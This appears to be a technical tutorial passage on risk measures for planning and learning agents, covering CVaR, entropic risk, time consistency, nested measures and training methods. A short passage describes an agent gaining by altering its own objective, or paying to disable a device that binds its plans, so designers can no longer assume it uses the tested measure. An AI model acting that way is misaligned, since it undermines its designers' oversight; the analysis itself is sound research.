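In the theorem, θ must be the same at every step but can be negative, which describes a risk-seeking agent. The theorem assumes that the measure is monotone and translation invariant and assigns a score of zero to a cost of zero. Law invariance here means that the score at the start depends only on the distribution of the total cost. "Relevant" means that a possible loss with no possible gain always scores above zero. Every law-invariant convex measure is relevant, but VaR is not, because it gives a sufficiently rare loss a score of zero.

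The theorem implies a simple test. Suppose a cost Z arises in the first step and an independent cost Z′ in the second. After the first step, the agent gives Z′ the same score whatever has happened, and translation invariance lets it add that score as a constant. Time consistency then requires

ρ(Z + Z′) = ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′)

CVaR at 5% fails this test for the two independent machines from the discussion of subadditivity, because it gives 80 for each machine but 103.2 for the two together. The entropic measure passes it for the same machines.

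The proof of the theorem reduces every risk to tiny coin flips. If a fair flip has a cost of either ε or −ε and a score of η, subtracting η from the cost gives a flip that scores zero. Law invariance means that such a flip also scores zero at every later step. Time consistency then means that a sequence of these flips scores zero under any stopping rule, provided the number of flips is bounded. With a suitable stopping rule, the running total can approximate any distribution of bounded costs. The agent's attitude to tiny flips therefore determines its score for everything else. The entropic measure gives η ≈ θε²/2 for small ε, so θ alone describes that attitude.

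Kupper and Schachermayer's result assumes an endless series of continuous random draws. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026) shows that two steps are enough, so designers cannot avoid the result by keeping runs short.

Dropping translation invariance admits more measures, but only those of expected utility. Under some continuity conditions and a strict form of monotonicity, Kupper and Schachermayer show that the score must be a certainty equivalent:

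ρ₀(Z) = u⁻¹(E[u(Z)])

Here u is a continuous, strictly increasing function that gives the harm of each total cost. An agent that maximizes the expected logarithm of its remaining reserves therefore keeps to its plans, even though a sure loss changes how much risk it will accept. If we also require translation invariance, de Finetti's result leaves only the entropic measure and the mean.

Expected utility also rules out the earlier reversal between policy X, which loses 100 with probability 10%, and policy Y, which loses 150 with probability 5%. An agent that minimizes CVaR at 5% prefers Y while a coin flip may still cancel the run, but switches to X once it knows the run will go ahead.

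### What coherence leaves

The table applies several measures to the original coin example.

| Measure | Safe state | Risky state | At the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 0 | −3.33 | −1.67 |
| Entropic, θ = 0.1 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.73 |
| Worst case | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| CVaR, α = 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Nested CVaR, α = 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the first three measures, applying the measure to the two later scores gives the score at the start. The expectation averages 0 and −3.33, and the worst case takes the larger of 0 and 10. The entropic measure approaches the expectation as θ approaches zero and the worst case as θ approaches infinity. At θ = 0.1, an agent that can wait for the coin before deciding plans to accept the sure cost of 1 only in the risky state. If it reaches that state, it still accepts, because 1 is less than the state's entropic score of 1.41.

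Coherence requires positive homogeneity, which the entropic measure satisfies only in its two limits. A measure that is coherent, law invariant and time consistent must therefore be either the expectation, which ignores risk, or the worst case, which ignores probability. CVaR, EVaR and expectiles are coherent and law invariant, so they can be time consistent only in settings where they reduce to one of those two. A designer who wants a measure between the two extremes has to give up coherence, law invariance or full time consistency.

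### Nesting and what it costs

Ruszczyński's *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009) gives up law invariance of the total. It introduces Markov risk measures, which are one-step measures that depend only on the agent's current state, and nests them. If each step i has its own cost Zᵢ, the score of a three-step run is

Z₁ + σ(Z₂ + σ(Z₃))

Under mild conditions, time-consistent measures must take this recursive form, as *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) recounts. This form also simplifies planning, because the agent can find the best action at each step by working backward.

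Nesting can make the agent far more cautious than the designer intended. Suppose a run has ten independent steps, each of which costs 1 with probability 0.1. The mean total is 1, and the CVaR of the total at 10% is about 2.85. The one-step CVaR at 10% is 1, because every outcome in the worst tenth costs 1. The nested score is therefore 10, which is the worst case and happens on average once in ten billion runs.

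A milder tail level helps only for runs of a particular length. With a one-step level of about 35%, the nested score of the ten-step run falls to 2.85, matching the static CVaR. But a run of 100 such steps then has a nested score of 28.5, while the 10% CVaR of its total is only about 15.5. Good luck at some steps tends to offset bad luck at others, and the nested score does not reflect this. Neither does the entropic measure, because its scores for independent steps add up.

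Roorda and Schumacher (2012), in *Membership Conditions for Consistent Families of Risk Measures*, expect "a VaR of VaR's" to be very conservative as well, but in the ten-step run this nested VaR can be far too lenient. At 10%, it is 0 when each step has a 10% chance of the cost, but 10 when each has an 11% chance. The VaR of the total is 2 in both cases.

The nested score also depends on when the agent receives information. Beiglböck and colleagues show that, under technical conditions, nesting law-invariant one-step measures gives exactly those time-consistent measures that depend only on the distribution of the cost and on how information about it arrives. They consider this the natural form of law invariance for decisions over time, and they consider ordinary law invariance a strong requirement because it ignores when uncertainty resolves.

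That dependence can lead to strange choices. Suppose a component has a 1% chance of a failure that costs 100, and the agent nests CVaR at 10%. If the agent learns nothing until the end, its score is 10. Now add a sensor that raises an alarm halfway through 10% of runs, including every run that ends in failure. After an alarm, the chance of failure is 10% and the CVaR is 100. The runs with alarms are the worst 10%, so the score at the start is also 100. The sensor does not change the distribution of the total cost, but the agent would accept a sure cost of up to 90 to switch it off. This penalty applies even if the alarm leaves time to prevent the failure, though the benefit of prevention may outweigh it. The entropic measure gives the same score with or without the sensor.

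Nesting can also make an agent less cautious. In the coin example, it lowers the score from 2.5 to 0 because the worst-case model can raise a probability by a factor of at most 1.5 in each step. Under the static CVaR, the worst-case model halves the probability of the risky state and then triples the chance of a loss within it. The static measure allows this because the factors along that path multiply to 1.5, but the nested measure does not allow a threefold increase in a single step.

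Ties cause a smaller problem. Suppose the agent nests CVaR at 50%, and a fair coin leads either to a state with a loss of 10 or to one where the agent can choose a loss of 0 or 5. The score at the start is 10 whatever it chooses. A plan to choose the loss of 5 is therefore optimal at the start, but the agent would drop it on reaching that state. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) states more generally that an optimal policy under nested CVaR may not be time consistent. An agent that works backward and picks the best action in each state avoids the problem.

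Majumdar and Pavone recommend nesting for robots, but concede that a nested score is harder to interpret than the CVaR of a run's total cost. Their fictional Robot Certification Agency could explain a deposit that covers the average cost of the worst 5% of runs, but would have trouble explaining one based on a CVaR of CVaRs, which can't be calculated from a histogram of total costs.

### Keeping to the first plan

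A designer who cares about total cost can use a static measure and make the agent keep to the plan it chose at the start. Suppose the agent in the coin example is offered a sure cost of 1 only after the coin lands. Refusing in both states gives a CVaR of 2.5 at the start, and accepting in both gives 1. The best plan is to refuse in the safe state and accept in the risky one, which makes the cost 0 or 1 with equal probability and gives a CVaR of 0.5/(2/3) = 0.75.

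An agent that recalculates will not carry out this plan. In the risky state, the gamble has a CVaR of 0, so the agent refuses the offer. Its actual behavior therefore scores 2.5 at the start, more than three times the best plan's score. An agent that commits in advance (precommitment) accepts the offer anyway.

Majumdar and Pavone would object to precommitment because it can make a robot's decision depend on scenarios it knows can no longer occur. If the safe state had brought a gain of 20 instead of a cost of 0, the best plan would have been to gamble in the risky state. An agent in the risky state therefore needs to know what would have happened in the safe one. This dependence is reasonable if the aim is to control the distribution over all runs, because the other runs determine which outcomes belong to the worst two-thirds.

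Another approach lets the tail level change with the history. *Time Consistent Decisions and Temporal Decomposition of Coherent Risk Functionals* (Pflug and Pichler, 2015) decomposes the starting measure into later measures that agree with it. For CVaR, the worst-case model multiplies the probability of each state by some factor, and when the agent reaches a state, its tail level is multiplied by that state's factor.

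For the original gamble, the worst-case model raises the probability of the safe state from 1/2 to 3/4 and lowers that of the risky state to 1/4. The tail level becomes 2/3 × 1.5 = 1 in the safe state and 2/3 × 0.5 = 1/3 in the risky one. The CVaRs at those levels are 0 and 10, and their average under the worst-case model is 3/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 10 = 2.5, which equals the score at the start. The lower tail level makes the agent more cautious in the risky state, so it would now accept the sure cost there.

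But the new levels depend on the plan. The best plan accepts the sure cost in the risky state. Under that plan, the risky state has the higher cost, so the worst-case model raises its probability to 3/4. The tail level there becomes 1, which makes the agent risk-neutral. The agent then refuses the sure cost because the gamble has a mean of −3.33, and so abandons the plan it used to calculate the level.

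Godbout and Durand show that the problem is general. In their example, the optimal plans for starting levels of 25%, 50% and 75% can all reach the same state with a tail level of 50%, yet each requires a different action there. No policy that depends only on the state and the current tail level can therefore be optimal for all three. The methods that work for a static measure instead track the threshold s and the running total cost, and they optimize whole runs.

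Designers should be careful with claims that a policy is time consistent. A time-consistent policy remains optimal at every later step, but which policy is optimal depends on how the agent scores its options at those steps. Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, call the underlying principle "rather vague" because it leaves that choice open. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) adds that several different sets of planning equations can fit the same static measure, so whether a policy is time consistent may depend on which equations the designer uses.

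*Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026) shows that, for almost any policy, one can construct later risk measures under which the policy is time consistent. The main condition is that the policy has a positive probability of an immediate cost no higher than that of any given alternative. Policy B, which has a one-in-a-hundred chance of costing 500, meets that condition against policy A's sure cost of 10, because B usually costs nothing. The constructed measures depend on the chosen policy and are not law invariant, so time consistency under them is not independent evidence that the policy is a good one.

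### Weaker forms of consistency

A designer can also choose a weaker condition, which Roorda and Schumacher call sequential consistency. It requires only that a risk certain to be acceptable later is acceptable now, and that a risk certain to be unacceptable later is unacceptable now. The score at the start then lies between the lowest and highest later scores. They argue that weaker conditions of this kind suit a measure used to set a reserve, whereas strong time consistency is standard for prices.

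CVaR with a fixed tail level fails the requirement for acceptable risks, since it scores the coin example 0 in both later states but 2.5 at the start. Acciaio and Penner write that it generally fails the other requirement too, but it always meets that one, because its score at the start is never below the average of the later scores.

Weber (2003), in *Distribution-Invariant Risk Measures, Information, and Dynamic Consistency*, finds that law-invariant measures that meet both requirements are, under weak conditions, utility-based shortfall risk measures. Such a measure is the smallest amount m that satisfies

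E[ℓ(Z − m)] ≤ z

where ℓ is an increasing loss function and z is a limit on the expected loss. An exponential ℓ gives the entropic measure, and one with two straight pieces gives an expectile. In the coin example, the expectile at τ = 2/3 is 0 in both states and 0 at the start, so the agent refuses the sure cost of 1 every time.

An agent that uses an expectile can still reverse its choice between two risky plans. With τ = 0.95, while the run might still be cancelled, policy Y scores 49.1 and policy X scores 50, so the agent prefers Y. If the run goes ahead, Y scores 75 and X scores 67.9, so it prefers X. Sequential consistency prevents reversals between a risky plan and a sure cost, but not between two risky plans.

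A designer might also let the entropic measure's θ change during a run, for example to make the agent less cautious as it gains experience. Acciaio and Penner show that only a constant θ gives full time consistency. If θ never rises, the amount set aside today is still enough, by today's standard, to cover what the agent will need to set aside tomorrow. They recommend this weaker property for regulators.

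### When an agent needs time consistency

One argument for time consistency is that other parties can exploit an agent that lacks it. Suppose a trader offers to take over the agent's original gamble for a fee of 1. The agent accepts, because this lowers its score from 2.5 to 1. After the coin lands, the trader offers to return the gamble with a payment of 0.10. The gamble now scores 0 in either state, so the agent accepts again. It has the same gamble as before and has lost 0.90, whichever way the coin landed and however the gamble turns out.

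Expectiles prevent this trade, but an agent using them would pay a small fee to swap X for Y before the possible cancellation, and another to swap back if the run goes ahead. It would lose at least the first fee in every case.

An agent with enough foresight can protect itself by refusing the first trade if it expects to take the gamble back, since the two trades together would leave it 0.90 worse off. But foresight creates another problem by giving the agent a reason to restrict its own later choices. When the sure cost of 1 is available only after the coin lands, the agent's best plan scores 0.75, but it predicts that it will abandon that plan and score 2.5. It would therefore pay up to 1.75 at the start for a device that forces it to accept the sure cost in the risky state. Once in that state, it would pay up to 1 to disable the device.

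The case against requiring time consistency is that risk scores recalculated during a run may not matter to anyone. A designer who wants to limit the average cost of the worst 5% of runs can measure it with the CVaR of the total cost. The worst 5% of all runs differ from the worst 5% of outcomes still possible in a particular situation, so recalculating CVaR halfway through at the same tail level doesn't measure what the designer wants to limit. Many trained agents also calculate no risk measure while they operate. Their plan is a policy that maps each situation to an action, and they follow it without reconsidering.

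The case against requiring time consistency is stronger than the case for it when engineers train a policy in advance and then leave it unchanged. A drone that follows such a policy has no later preferences for a trader to exploit. A static measure is suitable if the policy's actions can depend on the costs already incurred, and imposing time consistency by nesting could make the drone much too cautious for no benefit.

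Time consistency matters much more for an agent that replans as it goes. A robot that recalculates its route every second, using the CVaR of the remaining cost at a fixed level, can behave like the agent that planned for a score of 0.75 and ended up with 2.5, even with no trader involved. The same thing happens when a human operator recalculates the risk halfway through a mission and overrides the original plan. In these cases the designer should either give the planner the original threshold and the costs so far, or use a time-consistent measure.

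Exploitation by others becomes a practical concern when an agent makes repeated agreements and can reverse them. Entropic risk and other expected-utility measures prevent these reversals without making the score depend on when the agent learns things. Nesting a risk measure also prevents them, but the agent may then give up reward to avoid information.

An agent that can alter its own objective has the strongest reason to act on an inconsistency. In the coin example, it could gain 1.75 by its initial standard if it replaced its fixed tail level with a rule that made it accept the sure cost in the risky state. That change would happen to carry out the designer's aim, but the designer could no longer assume that the agent used the measure engineers had tested. The same concern applies to proposals to make advanced AI systems risk-averse.

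## Optimizing the risk of a whole run

A designer who chooses the CVaR of a run's total cost must then find the policy that minimizes it. Average cost is usually minimized with dynamic programming, which works backward from the end of the run. It finds the best action in each of the last states, records the expected cost from there, and uses those values to choose the best actions one step earlier. This works only if the best action in a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there.

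### Why working backward fails

CVaR violates that condition even in a two-stage run. Suppose a robot's first stage costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. After either outcome, the robot can accept a certain cost of 4 or take a gamble that costs 15 with probability 20% and nothing otherwise. The designer wants to minimize the CVaR of the total cost at α = 50%.

| Choice after a cost of 0 | Choice after a cost of 10 | CVaR of the total |
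|---|---|---|
| Sure cost | Sure cost | 14 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 14 |
| Gamble | Sure cost | 14.2 |
| Sure cost | Gamble | 13 |

The best plan is to gamble only after a bad first stage. A run that has already cost 10 is in the worst half whatever happens next, and CVaR averages the costs in that half, so the gamble's mean of 3 is better than the sure 4. After a first stage that cost 0, losing the gamble would move the run into the worst half.

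Dynamic programming on the remaining cost does not find this plan. It gives the sure cost a CVaR of 4 and the gamble a CVaR of 6, so it always chooses the sure cost and ends up with 14. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that the dynamic programming principle fails whether the agent minimizes CVaR or maximizes it.

### Adding the cost so far to the state

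In 2011 Bäuerle and Ott found a correct method, which Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) restate in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*. It starts from the minimization formula:

min over policies of min over s of { s + (1/α) E[max(Z − s, 0)] }

Two minimizations give the same result in either order, so the designer can fix the threshold s, find the policy with the smallest expected excess over s, and repeat this for other values of s.

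With s fixed, the agent needs to know only its ordinary state and its remaining budget, which is s minus the cost so far, so dynamic programming can work on the two together. In the example with s = 10, a free first stage leaves a budget of 10, and the expected excess over that budget is 0 for the sure cost and 1 for the gamble. A first stage that costs 10 leaves a budget of 0, and the expected excess is 4 for the sure cost and 3 for the gamble. The method therefore chooses the sure cost after a free first stage and the gamble after a costly one. This is the best plan, with an average excess of 1.5 and a score of 10 + 1.5/0.5 = 13.

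Trying thresholds s across the whole range is safer than following the slope. The best score is 16 at s = 0, 13 at s = 10 and 14 at s = 14. It stays flat at 14 between about s = 11.3 and s = 14, so a search that starts there and follows the slope would stop at the wrong plan.

If later costs are discounted by a factor γ, the budget after a cost c becomes (budget − c)/γ, because a unit of later cost uses up less of the budget. The tail level α is used only in the final search over s, so one table covering every budget works for every tail level.

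The method also extends beyond CVaR. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe a family called optimized certainty equivalents, which for costs have the form

min over s of { s + E[ℓ(Z − s)] }

where ℓ is a convex, increasing loss function. CVaR uses ℓ(x) = max(x, 0)/α, and an exponential ℓ gives the entropic measure. Extending the state works for the whole family.

### Charging for the excess as it arises

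Bäuerle and Ott's version penalizes the agent for the excess only at the end of the run, so an agent that learns by trial and error gets no signal about which of its actions caused the excess. Muni and colleagues also identify a mathematical problem with very long runs. Dynamic programming repeats an update until the values stop changing, but in Bäuerle and Ott's version this leads to the right answer only from a narrow class of starting values. No step adds a penalty of its own, so discounting shrinks any bounded starting values to zero.

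Their remedy is to charge for the excess when it arises. If b is the budget before a step and c is the cost of the step, the charge is

max(c − b, 0) − max(−b, 0)

Suppose the threshold is 10 and each of three steps has a cost of 6, so the total excess is 8. The original method assigns all 8 at the end, while the new one assigns 0, 2 and 6 to the three steps. Without discounting, both methods give the same total on any given run, and the discounted version differs only by an amount that the policy cannot affect, so the best policy does not change.

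With these charges, the updates converge from any bounded starting values. Past a known limit in either direction, changing the budget does not affect the result, so the designer can divide a finite range of budgets into a grid. Muni and colleagues bound the error in terms of the grid spacing. They apply the method to planning with a known model and to Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. Their analysis of the grid assumes costs are never negative, though they say it can be adapted.

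*Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* uses the same device for runs of fixed length and asks how much data the agent needs. Suppose a run has T stages that each cost at most 1, with at most S states and A actions per stage. The number of sampled transitions sufficient to come within ε of the best score is, up to logarithmic factors,

S × A × T⁴ × L²/ε²

Here L is the steepest slope of the function that the risk measure applies to the total cost. For the plain average, L = 1 and the bound matches the best possible rate. For CVaR, L = 1/α, so the bound is 400 times larger at α = 5%. The real requirement may be lower, because the bound covers many risk measures at once, and the number of runs needed to estimate the CVaR of a single fixed policy grows only in proportion to 1/α.

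### How a popular shortcut failed

In the paper that linked CVaR to model errors, Chow and colleagues proposed that the agent track a tail level, instead of a budget, as its extra variable. A tail level always lies between 0 and 1, so it is easy to divide into a grid. One table was supposed to contain the best policy for every starting level.

The method builds on Pflug and Pichler's decomposition from the previous section, in which the factors of the worst-case model also rescale the tail level. For every state and level, it chooses the action with the lowest score, assuming an adversary then picks the worst factors. Chow and colleagues gave proofs that this finds the optimal policy.

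Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that dynamic programming over risk levels may not find an optimal policy, however finely the levels are divided. They list five later papers whose claims of optimality fail for the same reason, and mention an application to motion planning for automated vehicles.

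Their counterexample has one decision and a tail level of 50%. The run starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, the agent can decline a gamble and receive 0, or accept it. The gamble loses 50 with probability 40% and gains 100 with probability 60%. In the second state, the agent has no choice and gains 10.

If the agent gambles, the worst half of its runs consists of the 20% that lose 50 and 30% that gain 10, so the CVaR is (10 − 3)/0.5 = 14. If it declines, the worst half loses nothing, so the CVaR is 0. The best achievable CVaR is 0, but the shortcut gives −4, which is a gain of 4.

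The error comes from the order in which the agent and the adversary choose. At a tail level of 50%, the adversary can at most double a probability, so it can give the first state any probability from 0 to 100%. The table shows the worst score it can cause.

| Probability of the first state | Score if the agent gambles | Score if it declines |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 14 | −6 |
| 60% | −4 | −4 |
| 100% | −40 | 0 |

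The definition of CVaR lets the adversary respond to the agent's plan. It answers the gamble with 40%, for a score of 14, and answers declining with 100%, for a score of 0. The shortcut makes the adversary commit to a probability first. The agent would decline at 40% and gamble at 100%, so the adversary does best with 60%, where both actions score −4. In general,

max over models of min over actions ≤ min over policies of max over models

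and the two sides can differ. Chow and colleagues had treated them as equal. The figure of −4 uses the exact tail level, so a finer grid cannot correct it.

The algorithm can return the wrong policy as well as the wrong score. With a starting level of 60%, the agent enters the first state at the same tail level, where the gamble and declining both score 0. If the algorithm breaks the tie in favor of the gamble, the agent's true CVaR is 14, while the value in its table is −4. Godbout and Durand analyze a three-action version in which the algorithm, starting from 50%, returns the second action although the third is better.

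They trace the error to tail levels that contradict each other. The algorithm's policy gambles at any level above 60%. If it breaks the tie by declining, the worst case for that plan gives all the probability to the first state, which would raise the tail level there to 100%. At that level, the policy would gamble. The table therefore leaves out the worst case for the plan the agent follows. Godbout and Durand prove that errors of this kind either leave a policy's score unchanged or make the policy look safer than it is, which is the more dangerous direction for a safety-critical agent.

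The decomposition still correctly calculates the CVaR of a fixed policy that ignores the tail level, because then no choice of action depends on the order. Hau and colleagues suspect this is why the mistake went unnoticed.

As the previous section explained, no single policy based on tail levels can be optimal for every starting level, so a better algorithm for the same table would not be enough. Godbout and Durand advise designers to train a separate policy for each level they care about. Methods that track the budget do not have this problem because they never swap a maximum and a minimum.

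Ni and Lai's decomposition of EVaR is wrong even for a fixed policy. Hau and colleagues correct it for that case, but the corrected version still fails when the agent has to choose a policy.

VaR is different because its decomposition contains no adversary. The VaR at 5% is the lowest cost that the agent exceeds in at most 5% of runs, and that 5% can be divided among states. With two equally likely states, each could have an exceedance probability of 5%, or one could have 10% and the other none. The division and the policy are both chosen to minimize VaR, so the order in which they are chosen does not matter. VaR, which ignores the size of disasters, is therefore the only one of these three measures for which the tail-level method finds the best policy.

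### Learning the whole distribution of costs

Another approach is distributional reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns the whole probability distribution of the future cost of each action in each state, rather than just the average. To update this distribution, the agent takes the one it has learned for the next state, discounts it and adds the cost of the current step.

Once the agent has these distributions, it can calculate the CVaR of each action and choose the action with the lowest. Muni and colleagues report that Lim and Malik showed in 2022 that existing methods of this kind optimize neither the static CVaR nor the nested one. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), however, describes the idea that a predicted distribution for each action lets the agent optimize a static risk objective.

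In the two-stage robot example, the greedy rule does not optimize the static CVaR, even with perfect distributions. At the second stage, it always chooses the sure cost of 4 over the option with a CVaR of 6. Its total CVaR is 14, while the best plan has 13. The rule misses the best plan because it applies the full tail level again in every state and ignores the cost the run has already accumulated.

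The greedy rule does not optimize the nested CVaR either. In the earlier example, two machines each have a 4% chance of a failure costing 100. At α = 5%, the total cost of running them one after the other has a static CVaR of 103.2 and a nested CVaR of 160. If the agent can avoid the job by accepting a cost of 120 at the start, the greedy rule still takes the job, because the learned distribution of the job's total cost has a CVaR of 103.2. An agent that minimized the nested CVaR would accept the cost of 120.

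Learning distributions is still useful if the agent chooses actions differently. Lim and Malik proposed a modification for static CVaR, but *Beyond CVaR* points out that it covers a special case in which some optimal policy needs only the ordinary state. *Beyond CVaR* uses distributional learning to find policies for spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of CVaR. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) combines learned distributions with policy gradients, the most popular way to train an agent on CVaR.

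### Learning from the worst runs

A policy gradient method adjusts the policy directly, without using a table of values. The policy is usually a neural network with many parameters. The agent samples a batch of runs, estimates how a small change in each parameter would affect the score, and moves the parameters in the direction that improves it.

Tamar, Chow and colleagues (2015) derived such gradients for every coherent measure in *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*. For CVaR, the gradient is

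(1/α) E[ max(Z − VaR, 0) × ∇ ln P(run) ]

The term ∇ ln P(run) is the change in the policy's parameters that would make the run more likely. The agent can calculate it without knowing the transition probabilities, because they do not depend on those parameters. Suppose the VaR is 60 and the worst five of 100 runs have costs of 70, 80, 100, 200 and 500. The update makes the actions in those runs less likely, with weights of 10, 20, 40, 140 and 440, and gives the other 95 runs zero weight.

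For other coherent measures, Tamar and colleagues solve a convex optimization problem to find the worst-case model on the sampled runs, then use it to reweight the runs. Their methods aim only for a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. The policy may need the cost so far as an input, but Muni and colleagues note that most policy gradient methods for CVaR leave it out.

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) studied the training problems in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. The first is that the agent discards 95% to 99% of its runs at the usual tail levels of 1% to 5%.

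The second problem is that the gradient can vanish. If the runs in the tail all have the same cost as the runs just outside it, Z − VaR is zero for every run the agent uses, and the agent stops learning. It also never learns from its good runs, because they are not in the tail. Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success.

In one maze experiment, an agent trained on CVaR never learned the path with the best CVaR. Every step in the maze costs 1, up to a maximum of 32, and reaching the target earns 16. The short path passes a checkpoint where, in 20% of runs, a guard charges a toll that averages 32. This path has the best average return, but the long path has the best CVaR at 5%. During training, the agent took the long path in up to half of the runs in a batch, but none of those runs was ever among the worst 5%. In most training steps, the worst runs had all wandered until they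 reached the maximum step cost of 32, so the gradient was zero.

Larger batches make this worse, because a better run is then less likely to land in the tail by chance. Greenberg and colleagues calculate that if an agent learns from the worst 5% of 400 runs, and the worst 25% of outcomes are identical, its chance of escaping within a million training steps is below one in ten million.

### Ways to use more of the runs

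Greenberg and colleagues combine two remedies. The first, soft risk, starts training with α at 100%, which is the plain average, and lowers it steadily to the target over the first 80% of training, so good runs count early on. The second, a form of importance sampling, uses a sampler that learns which conditions, such as a guard with a high toll, lead to bad outcomes and makes those conditions more frequent. In theory, sampling exactly from the worst 5% would reduce the variance of the gradient by a factor of at least 20.

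In the maze, the agent learned the long path only when it used both soft risk and the sampler. With soft risk alone, it learned the short path, and with the sampler alone, it remained blind to success.

In a second test, a car had to follow an erratic driver closely without colliding, with α at 1%. The combined method reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the baselines and avoided the rare accidents that the risk-neutral agent had. The standard CVaR method had a worse CVaR than the risk-neutral agent. In a third test, agents allocated servers to handle user requests. The standard CVaR agent kept eight servers running at all times, while the combined method kept five and added more when demand peaked.

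These are small simulated tasks, and the sampler requires control over the training conditions. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) also object in *Return Capping* that an agent that starts by optimizing the average can get stuck near the wrong policy if the best policy for the average is very different from the best one for CVaR. One of their tests is a game with 16 tokens and six bets, each won with probability 80%. Betting everything each time gives the best average but leaves the player with nothing in 74% of games.

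Mead and colleagues keep every run and cap the good returns. In terms of costs, any total cost Z below a floor C counts as C, and the agent minimizes the average of max(Z, C). They prove that the resulting policy has the best CVaR if C is the VaR of an optimal policy. This follows because max(Z, C) = C + max(Z − C, 0), so the agent is solving Bäuerle and Ott's problem with the threshold s fixed at C. To give feedback during the run, they also divide the capped return among the steps, much as Muni and colleagues did a year later.

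A floor lower than the cost of the agent's current failures keeps the gradient from vanishing. In the maze, a floor of 20 would make a failed run count as 32 and a successful one as 20, so the agent would learn to prefer success even if all of its worst runs cost 32. But the designer doesn't know the optimal policy's VaR in advance, so the algorithm gradually moves the floor, C, toward the current policy's VaR. To avoid a flat tail early in training, it also keeps C from rising above a limit slightly better than the score of a policy that does nothing. If that limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. The method consistently outperformed the baselines in several environments.

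### CVaR as a limit

A designer can also keep expected reward as the objective and limit the CVaR of a separate measure of harm H to some amount d. Lagrangian methods turn this limit into a price λ, and the agent minimizes

−E[reward] + λ (CVaR_α(H) − d)

Each training step changes the policy to lower this expression, then moves the threshold s in the CVaR formula toward the current VaR, then raises λ if the CVaR is above d or lowers it if the CVaR is below d. Chow and colleagues mention an earlier dynamic programming method that converges to an optimal constrained policy, but they consider it particularly difficult to implement.

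Adjusting the penalty weight λ on CVaR does not always lead to the best permitted policy. Suppose the CVaR limit is 60, and three policies have rewards of 20, 8 and 0 and CVaRs of 100, 50 and 0. The second policy has the highest reward within the limit, but the agent does not choose it at any value of λ. The agent prefers the first policy when λ is below 0.2 and the third when λ is above 0.2, so training alternates between them. If the limit were on average harm, a random mixture of the first and third policies could meet it exactly. With a limit on CVaR at 5%, a mixture may not help. If the first policy causes harm of 100 in half of its runs, using it 60% of the time still causes that harm in 30% of runs, so the CVaR remains 100.

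Treating risk as a limit is better than treating it as an objective when harm and reward have no common unit, or when a regulator has already set the acceptable level. A hospital robot's designer may know how much injury risk is tolerable but not how many deliveries an injury is worth. A limit also prevents the agent from giving up most of its reward for a small further reduction in a risk that is already acceptable.

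Minimizing CVaR is better than setting a limit on it when all the consequences are measured in one unit, such as money, or when nobody knows what level of risk is achievable. If no policy can meet the limit, λ keeps rising and the agent gets no useful guidance.

Limits are also vulnerable to estimation error, because nothing rewards the agent for staying well below them. If the limit is 50 and policy B's true CVaR is 120, B will still usually pass a check of 100 runs when none of them happens to contain a disaster.

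## Optimizing risk step by step

An agent that minimizes the CVaR of a run's total loss has to track the loss accumulated so far. With a nested risk measure, the agent needs only the current state and the step number. However, nesting can make the agent far more cautious than the designer intended, as explained in the discussion of time consistency.

### Working backward with a risk measure

Let V_t(x) be the lowest score the agent can achieve from state x at step t. The nested Bellman equation is

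V_t(x) = min over a of { c(x, a) + σ(V_{t+1}(X′)) }

Here c(x, a) is the immediate cost of action a, X′ is the random next state, and σ is a one-step risk measure. If σ is the expectation, this is ordinary dynamic programming. If the immediate cost is also random, it goes inside σ.

Suppose a drone can take a fast route that costs 2 or a slow route that costs 5. The slow route always ends in calm air, where landing costs nothing. The fast route ends in gusty air 10% of the time. In gusty air, the drone can either land immediately, with a 10% chance of a crash that costs 100, or divert, which always costs 20.

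The calculation starts with the last decision. With CVaR at 20% as the one-step measure, landing at once in gusty air scores (0.1 × 100)/0.2 = 50. Diverting scores 20, so the drone would divert, and the gusty state scores 20. One step earlier, the fast route scores 2 + (0.1 × 20)/0.2 = 12 and the slow route scores 5, so the drone takes the slow route. A drone that minimizes the mean would take the fast route and land at once even in gusts, for a mean of 3.

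Because σ is one of Ruszczyński's Markov risk measures, the agent can store a single score for each state and step.

### Estimating the risk of a transition

A learning agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, so it has to estimate σ(V_{t+1}(X′)) for each state and action. If σ is the expectation, a single observed transition gives an unbiased estimate, and the errors cancel over many visits. This doesn't work for CVaR, because the CVaR of one observed value is the value itself, so averaging over many visits gives the mean instead of the CVaR.

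It is impractical to fix this by simulating many next states from each state and calculating the CVaR of their scores, because each score is itself a CVaR that needs its own simulated next states. With 100 samples at each of ten steps, the simulation would have 10²⁰ paths.

*Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* describes a way around this for CVaR, in which the agent chooses a threshold s along with each action. After a transition to state x′, it records

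c + s + (1/α) max(V_{t+1}(x′) − s, 0)

For the drone's fast route with s = 0, this is 2 in calm air and 2 + 20/0.2 = 102 in gusty air. The average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 102 = 12, which is the correct score. Each state has its own threshold, so the agent needs no running total, but it has more choices to search.

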